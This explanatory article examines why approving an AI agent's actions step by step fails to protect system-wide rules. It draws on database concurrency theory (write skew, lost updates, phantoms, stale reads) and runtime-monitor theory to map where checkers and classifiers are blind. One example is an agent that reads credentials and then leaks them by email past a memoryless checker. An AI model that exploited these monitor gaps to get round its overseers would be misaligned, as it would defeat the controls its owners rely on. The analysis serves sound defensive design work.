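# Why approving an AI agent's actions one by one does not protect system-wide safety rules

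## What are step approval, system-wide invariants and transactions?

In step approval, a person, a program or a second AI model reviews each of an AI agent's actions separately and decides whether to allow it before it runs. An AI agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it search files, run commands, change database records, send messages or spend money. It chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. Several agents often work at the same time on the same files, servers and accounts.

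The owners of such systems care about conditions that apply to the whole system. For example, at least one working backup must survive, somebody must still hold administrator rights, and total spending must stay under a limit. Step approval deals with individual actions, not with these conditions. Database researchers faced the same mismatch in the 1970s, when many programs began to change the same records at once, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

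### The agent loop and the checker's place in it

Agents run in a cycle, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software first assembles a prompt, the text containing the user's request and the agent's instructions, and sends it to the model. The model then produces either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of another request. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user.

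Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in its guide to the loop. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file, and runs the tests again. They pass, and the agent reports to the user. The agent has made five tool calls, and each one is a step. A step is one action an agent takes on the outside world, whether it reads a file or changes one. An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of steps and observations in one run.

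Most of the time in a trajectory goes into the model's reasoning between steps. In *CoAgent*, a study of agents that work in parallel on shared systems, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that an agent's unit of work takes seconds to minutes, while a comparable unit in a database takes milliseconds. They also note that a value returned by a tool stays unchanged in the agent's context, the running text from which the model reasons. If somebody else then changes the real value, the agent keeps reasoning from the old one until it reads the value again or receives a message about the change.

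To delete a file or move money, the model requests a tool call, which other software carries out. Before that happens, a checker, which may be a person or a program, can approve or refuse the step. The run normally continues after a refusal. In Anthropic's software, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

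Three kinds of checker are in use, and Claude Code offers all of them.

The first is a person. In what Anthropic calls Manual mode, the software stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, and asks the user whether to proceed. The prompt typically shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command. The user can answer no, approve the command once, or approve it along with all later commands of the same form.

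That last answer creates a rule, and a set of rules is the second kind of checker, a fixed policy. Anthropic's permission rules can deny a tool call, ask the user about it, or allow it. For example, the deny rule `Bash(rm *)` stops Bash, the tool that runs shell commands, from running any command that begins with `rm`, the standard command for deleting files. The software checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A broad deny rule therefore overrides any allow rule, however specific.

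The third kind is a second model, called the classifier, which reviews actions in place of the user in auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its subscription plans were to start in this mode from August 14, 2026, and recent versions of the program use it by default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Claude Code's own requests to the classifier contain the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the tool calls other than read-only lookups. They leave out the tool results so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate the classifier directly. As a result, the classifier mostly judges an action without the information the agent based it on, although for some destructive commands the software supplies a fact about the current state, such as whether the user has unsaved work.

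The three kinds of checker work in a fixed order. Explicit rules generally come first. Most read-only actions and edits inside the agent's working folder then go through without review, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the person. The checkers differ a good deal in how many dangerous commands they catch, but each judges a single pending step.

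### Rules about one action and rules about the whole system

We first need to define precisely what such a verdict is supposed to protect. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987) treat a database as a set of named data items, each with a value, in *The Problem*, the opening chapter of a standard database textbook. The state of the database is the values of all its items at one moment. An item may be as small as a field in a record or as large as a whole page of a disk, and the theory deliberately leaves its size open. For agents, the items are files, database tables, shared documents, server settings and whatever else their tools can reach.

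An invariant is a condition on the state of the whole system that must hold at all times. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a function I, where I(D) is true if the state D is valid and false otherwise. The paper's running example is a payroll system in which no two employees may have the same ID number and every employee must belong to a department.

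The rules that owners of agent systems want to keep have the same form. "There is always an administrator" means that at least one account has administrator rights. "Spending stays under the limit" means that all purchases together, whichever agent made them, do not exceed a given figure. Anthropic's software lets a developer set such a cap, and spending by subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts, counts toward it. The department rule is a case of "no dangling reference", which means that whenever one record points to another, the other must exist. The same rule covers a web page that links to a file and a program that depends on a library.

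Eswaran, Gray and colleagues (1976) remarked in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System*, which set out much of this theory, that designers never state most of these conditions explicitly, even though all programs and users depend on them. They thought a complete list would be about as large as the system itself. They assumed an explicit list anyway for the sake of argument, and the same assumption is useful here.

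The deny rule on `rm` depends only on the command, so the checker can apply it by reading the request, and the answer will be the same tomorrow. Whether a request breaks an invariant can also depend on the current state of the system. For example, a request to remove Bob's administrator rights is harmless if Alice is also an administrator, but otherwise it leaves the system with no administrator. The text of the request is identical in both cases, so the checker can't distinguish them by reading it.

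Let s be a step and s(D) the state that results when s runs in state D. A rule about one action is a function of s only. An invariant I is a function of the state, so to check a step against it, the checker must work out whether I(s(D)) is true. This requires knowing D, or at least the part of D that affects the answer.

The part that matters depends on both the step and the rule. The footprint of a step is the set of items it reads and writes, and an invariant can cover many more items than the step changes. Removing Bob's rights writes only Bob's account, but the rule concerns all accounts. A careful agent would first read the list of administrators, and the footprint of that read covers every account on the list. A purchase adds one entry to the books, but the spending limit concerns every entry. Deleting a department writes only the department's record, but the rule against dangling references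 also concerns the employees who belong to it.

Footprints also depend on how finely one divides the state. Two agents that edit different lines of a file have overlapping footprints if the whole file counts as one item, but not if each line is a separate item. Footprints are also hard to know in advance. Eswaran and colleagues found it usually impossible to tell exactly which part of the state a program would use by examining the program. Predicting an agent's footprint is even harder, because its plan takes shape during the run. Lyu and colleagues observe that agents often read far more than they change, for example when they search entire code repositories or list everything in a section of a server cluster.

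### Transactions and histories

Eswaran and colleagues explained in 1976 why a system cannot, in general, protect an invariant by testing it at every write and refusing any write that would make it false. Suppose one bank account holds $100 and another $50, and the rule is that a transfer must not change the total. A program moves $30 from the first to the second. It has to write the two balances one after the other, and between the writes the accounts hold $70 and $50, which is $30 short. A checker that enforced the rule at every write would refuse the first half of every transfer.

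Their solution was to group actions into transactions, each a set of reads and writes treated as one unit. Bernstein et al. give the transfer as a short program. It issues Start and reads the balance of the paying account. If the balance is too small, it issues Abort, and the database undoes whatever the transaction has done. Otherwise it writes the reduced balance, reads the other account, writes the increased balance, and issues Commit, which makes all its effects permanent. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traced the idea to contract law, where the parties may negotiate for as long as they like before one formal act binds all of them or none.

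The transaction gives the word "consistency" its meaning in this field: each transaction, run alone, takes a valid state to a valid state. In symbols, if I(D) is true and T is a transaction, then I(T(D)) is true. The $30 shortfall is therefore no violation, as long as the transfer finishes and nobody acts on the halfway state. For an invariant, "at all times" has to mean before and after transactions and not during them. (Engineers also use "consistency" for agreement between several copies of the same data, which is a different property.)

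The phrase "run alone" limits the definition to a transaction that has the system to itself from start to finish. It does not cover what happens when another transaction acts partway through. Eswaran and colleagues also assume the property rather than prove it. That assumption is reasonable for a bank transfer, because a programmer wrote the procedure in advance and could test it. An agent puts its procedure together as it goes along, so someone has to make sure that each piece is sound. Under step approval, that job falls to the checker.

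With an agent, it is also less clear where one transaction ends and the next begins. A banking program marks the boundaries with Start and Commit. An agent loop usually has no such marks, and Lyu and colleagues stress that on a live system a write takes effect the moment it runs. One could count every tool call as a transaction, or count reading the administrator list, reasoning about it and removing Bob's rights as a single transaction, since the removal makes sense only in view of what the agent read. Lyu and colleagues treat an agent's whole task as the unit. Step approval in effect uses the smallest unit, the single tool call, whatever the agent's reasons for making it.

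When several transactions run at once, their reads and writes mix. A history is the order in which this happened, written as a single sequence. The notation in Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, is compact: r stands for a read, w for a write, c for a commit and a for an abort; the number identifies the transaction, and the item stands in brackets. For example:

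`r1[x] r2[y] w1[x] c1 w2[y] c2`

A history interleaves the reads and writes of all the agents, unlike a trajectory, which belongs to one agent. In one history, for example, transaction 1 reads item x, transaction 2 reads item y, transaction 1 writes x and commits, and transaction 2 writes y and commits. A history can also show agents affecting one another indirectly, through shared data. In the textbook's model, transactions affect one another only through the data they share, and a message between two of them counts as an item that one writes and the other reads. Messages between agents can be treated the same way.

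A history leaves out clock time, the agents' reasoning and the approvals. A banking program spends a few milliseconds between reading x (`r1[x]`) and writing it (`w1[x]`), but an agent may spend minutes. The checker makes its decision during that interval.

Suppose several agents work on one system, and a checker reviews each step before it runs. The checker looks at the system's state and approves the step only if the state it sees would still satisfy the invariant afterward. If the checkers never make a mistake and approve every step, does the invariant hold?

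## When is checking every step enough?

If the checkers make no mistakes, the invariant does hold, provided that four premises are true. The proof is a short induction.

Let D₀ be the starting state, and suppose I(D₀) is true. The agents propose steps s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and the checker decides on them one at a time. Let Dₙ be the state after the nth decision. The checker approves sₙ only when I(sₙ(Dₙ₋₁)) is true. If it approves sₙ, the step runs and Dₙ = sₙ(Dₙ₋₁). If it refuses, the state stays the same, so Dₙ = Dₙ₋₁.

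We can show by induction that I(Dₙ) is true for every n. For n = 0, this is the assumption about the start state. Now suppose that I(Dₙ₋₁) is true. If the checker refuses sₙ, the state doesn't change, so it is still valid. If the checker approves sₙ, the new state is sₙ(Dₙ₋₁), which the checker has just checked is valid. Either way I(Dₙ) is true, so every state that the system can reach is valid.

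In the Alice and Bob example, the checker approves one agent's request to remove Bob's rights because Alice still has hers, then refuses a second agent's request to remove Alice's. The proof holds regardless of how many agents there are or what they intend.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives a proof of this kind, showing by induction over approvals that no reachable state in its framework violates an invariant. The proof works because the framework checks the state that results from each approved action. According to the paper, a guarantee based only on the earlier state and the proposed action would be weaker. The two kinds of check agree only if the action has the expected effect, which is one of the four premises.

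### The four premises

The rule "one backup must survive" can illustrate all four. Suppose there are two backups, A and B, and an agent asks to delete B.

The checker must have access to all the state that the rule mentions. If it has access only to the folder that holds B, it can't determine whether A still exists. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, work out exactly how such a partial view limits a checker, which they call a guard. In their example, an agent helps Oma renew her passport. Oma confirms a draft of the form, then edits it, and nothing records the edit. The agent then asks to mark the confirmed draft as ready. A guard that cannot observe the edit receives the same information whether or not it took place, so it has to approve in both situations or refuse in both. The best safe guard approves a step only when it would be acceptable in every situation consistent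 with what the guard observes. It therefore refuses some harmless requests, and it refuses more of them as the number of possible situations grows.

A more capable checker does no better here, because reasoning about the same record cannot reveal an edit missing from it. Another source of information, such as a service that reports edits, would help. Alglave and Cousot also prove that choosing the smallest sufficient set of such sources is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. With two backups, the obvious choice is to list both folders, but the choice may be less clear for a rule that draws on a dozen systems.

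The system's state must stay the same from the check until the action takes effect. Suppose A and B both exist when the checker approves deleting B, but another agent deletes A before the command runs. The approval was correct when the checker gave it, but neither A nor B is left after the command runs. This is the failure that database researchers studied most closely, and the next section covers it.

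The predicted effect of each action must also match its real effect. An agent might ask to run a script that clears old logs, and the script might follow a link into the backup folder and delete the files there. The checker would then have evaluated I(s(D)) for an s that differs from what the script did. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorization rules with a verified monitor behind it, explicitly assumes that tools perform only the effects they declare. Sometimes a call's outcome is unknown, for example because the connection failed after the request went out, so Agenra counts every approved attempt against the agent's quota, whether or not the call succeeded. This is cautious for a spending limit, but it would be unsafe for a rule such as "delete the old backup only after writing a new one", because a failed attempt to write the new backup would count as a success.

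Finally, every change must pass the checker. If a nightly cleanup job deletes old backups without asking anyone, the induction does not cover the resulting state. Alglave and Cousot give a more general condition, under which an invariant holds throughout a run if it holds at the start and if all approved steps and all changes outside the checker's control preserve it. A job that only adds backups can therefore bypass the checker without harm. A later section covers how often real agents bypass the checker.

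Other proofs about agents make much the same assumptions under different names. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove that their system keeps an agent out of forbidden states, assuming mediation, abstraction, freshness and atomicity. Mediation means that every protected effect goes through the checker. Abstraction means that the checker's model of the state and the effects is accurate. Freshness and atomicity together mean that nothing changes between the check and the effect, which the system ensures by checking each effect again as it commits. Agenra's proofs assume that calls happen one at a time.

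The right fix depends on which premise has failed. Showing the checker both backup folders won't fix the problem with the link in the log script, and describing that script accurately won't help with the nightly job.

### One agent and a missing memory

Some violations need only one agent. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a credentials file, because it needs a password to run the tests, and to send email, because it reports its results that way. If it reads the credentials and then sends an email, the password may leave the company. A checker that looks only at the email sees a permitted action. If the password is encoded or paraphrased, even careful reading of the email may not reveal it.

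The induction fails in this case because its first premise is false, even though nobody else is working on the system and every tool does exactly what it should. Reading the file leaves the files and mailboxes unchanged but adds a password to the agent's context. The rule against leaks concerns what the agent has read, and the state the checker examines doesn't include that.

One bit of memory repairs it. The checker keeps a record, "has read secrets", which starts at 0, and decides as follows:

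| Proposed step | Record is 0 | Record is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the credentials | Approve, and set the record to 1 | Approve |
| Send an email | Approve | Refuse |
| Anything else | Approve | Approve |

The induction works again if we apply it to the pair (state, record) instead of the state alone. The invariant is that no email has been sent after the credentials were read. It is true at the start, and no approved step can make it false.

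*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) uses the same device, a two-state machine that forbids any Send after a FileRead. Schneider warns that the machine works only if "Send" covers every way of sending a message, and a system may have many, some of them well hidden. The warning applies equally to agents, since one that cannot send email may still be able to post to a website or push code to a public repository.

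The record also blocks harmless actions. Once the agent has read the credentials, it can't send even a harmless progress report. When several agents work together, one record per agent is not enough, because the agent that read the credentials can pass them to a helper whose record is still 0.

*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) addresses the same problem in ordinary programs. The security systems of the time decided what code could do by looking at the calls still in progress. If A called B, B finished, and A then called C, the check on C ignored B, even though B might have left behind a dangerous value. In one of the paper's examples, a trusted library calls an unknown routine and then deletes the file named in a variable that the routine may have changed.

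They proposed that a program's current rights should be only those shared by all the code that has run so far. Once code without the right to delete files has run, the program loses that right, unless trusted code deliberately restores it. A new thread (a strand of the program that runs in parallel) starts with the current rights of the thread that created it, and when two threads join, the program keeps only the rights that both still have. If the same rules applied to agents, a helper would inherit the record "has read secrets" from the agent that started it, and a main agent would inherit it from any helper whose results it accepts. All this needs very little storage, and a string of bits is enough if the set of possible rights is small and fixed.

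A checker without memory can also fail when no secrets are involved. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that is repairing a failed deployment. The agent can select an unreviewed version of the program, record a review of it, and direct customers' traffic to it. In one run it does all three in that order, which is fine, and in another it skips the review. The last step is the same in both runs, so a checker without memory must either allow it in both or block it in both, and will be wrong about one of them. A test of the final state would detect the problem only after customers had reached the unreviewed version.

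Until recently, most tools for agents had little of this memory. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (August 2026), a survey, concluded that monitors acting during a run guarantee safety for only one or a few steps. Newer designs track the history. *LEANGUARD* (2026) treats each request as a proposed change of state, and whether it is allowed may depend on earlier actions, what the user has been shown, or whether the agent has already tried the operation. *Sapien* (2026) translates a policy into a machine like Schneider's and updates the machine's state during the run. The machine also stores the results of particular calls, so a policy can let an agent forward one company's invoice to the accounts department but not another message from the same search.

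The single bit is simpler in theory than in practice. In *Tether* (2026), another engine of this type, a benchmark policy has 24 rules, seven of which protect secrets, and many exceptions. So many rules are easy to get wrong, so Tether has a language model either prove that a bad state, such as secret data in the agent's context, is unreachable under the policy, or propose a sequence of steps that reaches it. A later section covers experiments on how much seeing the history helps in practice.

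### What a monitor can enforce at most

Schneider's paper is the classic analysis of what adding memory can achieve. It covers any mechanism that monitors the steps of a single run and stops the run when it is about to break a policy. The mechanism can use a record of everything that has happened so far, but not information about future steps or other runs. Most access controls in operating systems work this way, as does step approval with memory.

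Schneider derives three requirements that a policy must meet if such a monitor is to enforce it:

1. Each run must pass or fail by itself, because the monitor never sees more than one.
2. If the beginning of a run is unacceptable, every continuation must be unacceptable too. The run might end at any moment, so the monitor can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will put it right.
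3. Every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after some finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have occasion to stop it.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties. A safety property rules out some definite bad event, and nothing that happens afterward can undo a violation. Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

The rules about backups, administrators and spending are all safety properties. If a run ever reaches an invalid state, the part of the run up to that point is the bad beginning, and restoring the backup an hour later does not change the fact that there was none for that hour. The rule about credentials and email is also a safety property, so Schneider's result does not rule out enforcing any of these rules. It also implies that a separate monitor can guard each rule and that together the monitors enforce all of them, because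 stopping additional runs never violates a safety property.

"At most" matters because monitors can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that limits how many seconds anyone can wait for a resource. A violation happens at a definite time, but the monitor can't prevent it because it can't stop the clock. If the rule instead counts the program's own steps, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the limit.

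A checker of agents usually refuses a step and lets the run continue, whereas Schneider's monitor ends the run. Schneider notes that also allowing the monitor to report the violation, so that the program can try something else, does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, restates the result for gates that can allow, block or replace an agent's tool calls. Ray requires that a gate never let a violation through and never interfere with a run that obeys the policy. A gate can meet both requirements exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to distinguish acceptable beginnings of a run from unacceptable ones. Being able to replace calls does not make more policies enforceable, though it can make a refusal less disruptive.

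The theorem assumes that the gate correctly evaluates the conditions in its policy. One of Ray's examples is an assistant that must not transfer more than a fixed sum c to any recipient in one day. The gate keeps a counter for each recipient and day and approves a transfer of v only if the amount already sent plus v is at most c. The gate can do this arithmetic correctly every time. Another of Ray's policies forbids emailing personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. A judge who can err must decide whether a message contains personal data, so the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy.

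### How much a monitor has to remember

One bit of memory was enough for the credentials, while Ray's transfer limit takes a set of counters. In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) asked which policies become enforceable as a monitor's memory grows. A monitor with no memory gives the same answer to the same request every time, as a fixed deny rule on a shell command does. At the other extreme, a monitor keeps the full sequence of events.

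Fong places the shallow history automaton between them. It records which events it has approved, but not their order or how often each occurred. Its memory is a set H, which becomes H ∪ {a} when the automaton approves an event a. It uses only this set to decide whether to approve the next event.

Many real policies can be enforced with a record of which actions have occurred, without their order. The rule on credentials and email is one of these, because it has the form "refuse b if a has already occurred". Fong's main example is the Chinese Wall policy from consulting, which keeps an adviser who has seen one client's confidential files away from the files of that client's competitors. To apply it, a monitor needs a record of whose files the adviser has opened, but not the order in which they were opened.

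A shallow history fails when order does matter, which Fong proves with a small artificial policy. The policy permits only the sequences a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c, along with the beginnings of both. After a and b in either order, the monitor's memory is the same set {a, b}. It must approve c next to permit the first sequence and d next to permit the second. But then it also approves a, b, d, which the policy forbids. No monitor limited to this memory can enforce the policy, because the set doesn't record whether a or b came first.

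Coding agents run into the same problem with the rule that a program may be deployed only if the tests have passed since the last edit. "Edit, test, deploy" obeys the rule and "test, edit, deploy" breaks it, but the monitor has to treat them alike because the shallow history before the last step is {edit, test} in both cases. The monitor can't correctly enforce a spending limit either. If the limit is $100 and the agent keeps buying the same $40 item, the third purchase is the first to exceed the limit, but the set of past events is the same before the second and third purchases.

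The rule on tests is easy to enforce if the monitor can erase entries from its set, an approach Fong also analyzes. If each edit erases "test", the set contains "test" only when a test has followed the last edit. Erasing entries makes more policies enforceable, though Fong proves that some remain unenforceable whatever the monitor erases. Which policies are enforceable also depends on how events are described. If every event includes its position in the sequence, the set {(edit, 1), (test, 2)} records the order, and a monitor with a shallow history can enforce whatever one with a full history can. The designer of a checker therefore has to decide both how to describe events and what to keep of them, and a poor choice in one can undo a good choice in the other.

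### Obligations

Even a monitor that remembers everything has limits. For example, refusing steps can't enforce obligations, which are rules that something must happen later. Suppose someone must reconcile every payment later by matching it to an invoice. The monitor can't reject a proposed payment for being unreconciled, because every payment is unreconciled at that point. Once the payment has gone out, no other step breaks the rule, because the reconciliation could still come next. If the agent then stops working, the payment may never be reconciled, and the monitor has no step to refuse.

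Ray proves this for the rule that a confirmation must follow every payment. If a gate allows the first payment, the confirmation may never come, and the payment can't be reversed. If the gate blocks the payment, it interferes with a run in which the confirmation would have followed. Blocking every payment would satisfy the rule, but few owners would want such a gate. Schneider makes the corresponding point about a shop. After a customer has paid, a monitor can refuse every action by the shop except delivering the service, but it can't make the shop deliver.

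One of two ways around this is to replace the gate with a more powerful monitor, which holds the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation and then releases both. Ray shows that such a monitor can enforce the rule. But this works only if the payment can wait, and often it can't. If the confirmation is the bank's receipt, for example, the bank won't issue it until the money has moved.

The other way is to replace the obligation with a safety property that limits the damage. For example, a checker can enforce "never more than three unreconciled payments at once" by refusing the fourth. This rule is weaker than what the owner wants, since three payments may stay unreconciled forever. Someone has to start the work of reconciling them, which a checker that only responds to requests never does.

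### Rules that compare several runs

The other limit concerns rules that no single run can break. Schneider's example is information flow. Whether a program reveals a secret x through its output y depends on what y would have been in a run where x was different. Such rules are called hyperproperties. They are conditions on sets of runs, whereas a safety property is a condition on each run separately.

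*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. In its example, an assistant has to find a time for a team meeting and may share when its user is free or busy, but not why. Suppose the slots at 10 and 11 are free and another slot is taken. The assistant offers 10 if the user has an ordinary meeting in the taken slot, and 11 if the user has a confidential job interview there. Either offer reveals only that a slot is free, which the assistant may share, but anyone who knows the pattern can infer the interview from an offer of 11.

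To state the rule, write p(t) for the purpose and the other ordinary inputs of a run t, v(t) for what the purpose allows the assistant to take into account, and o(t) for what the assistant discloses. (This simplifies the paper's notation.) A set of runs obeys the rule if, for any two runs t and t′ in it:

p(t) = p(t′) and v(t) = v(t′) imply o(t) = o(t′)

The rule requires the disclosure to be the same whenever the purpose and the permitted information are the same. In the example, both runs have the same purpose and free slots but different offers, so together they break the rule. Two finite runs are always enough to show a violation, which makes the rule a 2-safety hyperproperty.

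The main theorem is that a monitor that examines runs separately and never raises a false alarm detects no violations of this rule. A set that contains only one run, t, obeys the rule, because the only comparison is between t and itself, and o(t) = o(t). Flagging t would therefore be a false alarm. This is true of every run, so the monitor can never flag anything.

The result holds for any monitor, however intelligent and however much of the run it sees, but it depends on how the rule defines a violation. Under that definition, even a run in which the assistant's notes read "avoid 10 because of the interview" is not a violation by itself, because the assistant might have offered the same slot whether or not there was an interview, and then the offer would have revealed nothing. A sensible monitor would still raise the alarm and would usually be right, but it could also raise false alarms.

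Pandey and colleagues conclude that there are three ways to detect such violations: accept some false alarms, test the agent offline with varied hidden information, or compare runs during operation. The rule on credentials and email accepts false alarms, because it blocks all email after the agent reads the secrets, even messages that don't depend on them. Comparing runs is harder with language models because their choices are partly random. An assistant that picks randomly between two free slots will sometimes offer different ones in identical situations without revealing anything. A difference between two runs is therefore weak evidence, and any finite number of samples can show only that a leak is likely or unlikely.

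The theorem matters less for the rules about backups, administrators and spending, because a single run can break any of them. Pandey and colleagues include five concerns in an agent's authorization policy: intent, purpose, provenance, consent and delegation. Of these, purpose, as just defined, is the one that requires comparing runs in this strict form.

A system can also prevent these violations without detecting them. Pandey and colleagues suggest producing each disclosure from the permitted information alone, so that the part of the system that proposes a time never receives the reasons in the calendar. Another way is to remove the agent's choice about what to disclose. Under their theorems, checking the rule requires comparing runs only if the permitted information leaves the agent such a choice. If the assistant must always offer the earliest free slot, it has no choice, and an ordinary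 checker can verify the offer from the list of free slots.

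## How can two agents break a rule that both have checked?

The proof that perfect checking protects an invariant assumes that nothing changes between a check and the action it approves. When two agents work at the same time, that assumption can fail even if every agent and checker has read the true state.

Suppose there are two backups, x and y, and at least one must survive. Agent 1 is freeing disk space. It lists the backups, finds both, and asks to delete x. Agent 2, doing the same job for another team, also finds both and asks to delete y. Before either deletion runs, a checker looks up the backups for each request, works out that one would remain, and approves. Both deletions then run, and no backup is left.

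With the values written in, the history is:

`r1[x=1] r1[y=1] r2[x=1] r2[y=1] w1[x=0] w2[y=0] c1 c2`

Transaction 1's reads include what agent 1 looked up and what the checker looked up for it. Transaction 2's reads include the same for agent 2. Every read returned the correct value.

The interleaving caused the loss, because running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have prevented it. If agent 1 finishes before agent 2 begins, agent 1 deletes x. Agent 2 then finds only y, and if it asks to delete y anyway, the checker refuses. The final state is x = 0, y = 1. If agent 2 runs first, the final state is x = 1, y = 0. The history above ends with both at 0, which neither serial order can produce, so it is not serializable.

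Only agent 2's approval was out of date when its action ran. Agent 1 deleted x while y still existed, so the reason for approving that deletion was still true. By the time agent 2 deleted y, x was gone. If agent 2 had been slightly faster, agent 1's approval would have been the outdated one.

This diagnosis depends on where the transactions begin and end. If every tool call is a separate transaction, the history is already serial, because the calls ran one after another. The fault is then in the call "delete y", which breaks the rule when it runs alone in a state without x. The loss is a concurrency failure only if the reading, the approval and the deletion count as one transaction, and step approval doesn't make them run as one.

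### Write skew

Berenson and colleagues named this failure write skew and gave it the code A5B. One transaction reads x and writes y, another reads y and writes x, each reads before the other writes, and both commit:

`r1[x] ... r2[y] ... w1[y] ... w2[x] ... (c1 and c2 occur)`

The dots stand for any other actions. The history of the two backups fits the pattern once x and y change places.

In an example from Berenson and colleagues, a bank lets either of two jointly held accounts go negative as long as the sum x + y stays positive. Both accounts hold 50, and two transactions each withdraw 90. Alone, either withdrawal leaves a total of 10. If they overlap, each transaction can read both balances before the other writes. Transaction 1 then sets y to −40, transaction 2 sets x to −40, and both commit. The total is now −80, although the researchers stress that each transaction acts properly in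 isolation.

Gómez Ferro and Yabandeh (2012), in *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation*, give an example with the same numbers as the backups. Two items, x and y, both start at 1, and their sum must stay above 0. Two transactions each subtract 1 from a different item only if the rule allows it, yet both items end at 0. They point out that this can happen even if each transaction checks the rule before it commits. A tutorial from the database company Cockroach Labs uses a hospital where at least one doctor must be on call, a rule with the same form as the one that somebody must hold administrator rights.

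The pattern is not always harmful. Two agents that each read the same two settings files and edit different ones can produce the same history, but they break no rule unless a rule connects the files. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* therefore defines write skew for agents by its result, as a run that reaches a state that breaks a rule spanning more than one sub-agent's view. This definition excludes the harmless cases, but it also includes violations unrelated to timing.

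### Snapshot isolation and lost updates

Databases often permit write skew because they use snapshot isolation, in which a transaction reads a fixed copy of the committed state as it was when the transaction started. Its reads also include its own writes, but not those of transactions that overlap with it in time.

When a transaction is ready to commit, the database checks the transactions that have committed since this one started. If any of them wrote an item that this transaction also wrote, the database aborts it. Berenson and colleagues call this rule first-committer-wins.

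The rule prevents lost updates. In their example, x is 100, one transaction adds 30 and another adds 20:

`r1[x=100] r2[x=100] w2[x=120] c2 w1[x=130] c1`

The result should be 150, but x ends at 130 because transaction 1 overwrites x and loses the 20 that transaction 2 added. Under first-committer-wins, transaction 1 aborts because transaction 2 has already committed a write to x, and can then start again from 120 and reach 150. Two agents can lose an update to a file in the same way. Each reads the file, adds a line to its own copy and saves the whole file, so the later save erases the line that the other agent added.

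The rule doesn't catch the loss of the backups. Agent 1 writes only x and agent 2 writes only y, so their writes don't overlap and both transactions commit. The database never compares what one agent read with what the other wrote.

Whether the database detects the conflict depends on how much data it treats as one item. If it treated the folder with both backups as one item, both deletions would write to that item, and one agent would have to abort. But one agent would also have to abort when two agents were adding unrelated files to the folder.

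First-committer-wins also aborts some transactions unnecessarily. Suppose one agent reads a status page and updates it, while a second replaces the page without reading it and commits last. The result is the same as if the first agent had finished before the second began, but the rule aborts the second agent's transaction. Gómez Ferro and Yabandeh conclude that preventing two concurrent transactions from writing the same item is neither sufficient nor necessary for serializability.

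The name of a database setting can also be misleading. *Making Snapshot Isolation Serializable* (Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues, 2005) reports that write skew occurred on an Oracle database set to "serializable" because that setting provided a form of snapshot isolation.

### A conflict over an item that does not exist yet

In another example from Berenson and colleagues, a set of job tasks may not add up to more than 8 hours. The current sum is 7. Two transactions each read the tasks, find room for one more hour, and add a one-hour task. The sum is now 9. If P is the search that finds the tasks, and a and b are the new ones, the history is:

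`r1[P] r2[P] w1[insert a to P] w2[insert b to P] c1 c2`

First-committer-wins doesn't help, since a and b are different items. In the backup case, agent 1 could also have asked the system to keep y unchanged until it finished. Here the agent has no item to name in such a request, because it would need protection against a task that nobody has created yet.

Fekete and colleagues use a variant in which the employee has no tasks that day. Two transactions each find an empty list and add five hours, for a total of ten. Locking the tasks that the search returned would not prevent this, because there were none to lock.

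In this kind of conflict, called a phantom, the result of a search changes because someone else adds, alters or removes a matching item. Agents search constantly, and they are exposed to phantoms whenever a decision depends on what a search did *not* find. A shared spending limit can be broken in the same way as the limit on hours, because every purchase adds a new entry (a later section covers shared budgets).

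### Stale reads

In the history of the backups, agent 2 acted on a value that had changed after agent 2 read it. Khan (2026) studies this failure, called "stale-generation", in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. Khan divides an agent's operation into three phases: the agent reads some items, the model generates its plan, and the agent writes.

The operation is stale if another agent writes a new value to an item during the middle phase. In symbols, let agent 1 read item c at time r and write its results at time w, and let agent 2 write c at time t. The anomaly occurs if

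r < t < w, and the value that agent 1 read differs from the value that agent 2 wrote.

In Khan's example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June.

A snapshot doesn't prevent this, because an agent that reads the date again just gets the same old answer. Khan shows that the system must also ensure that the items an agent has read haven't changed by the time the agent commits.

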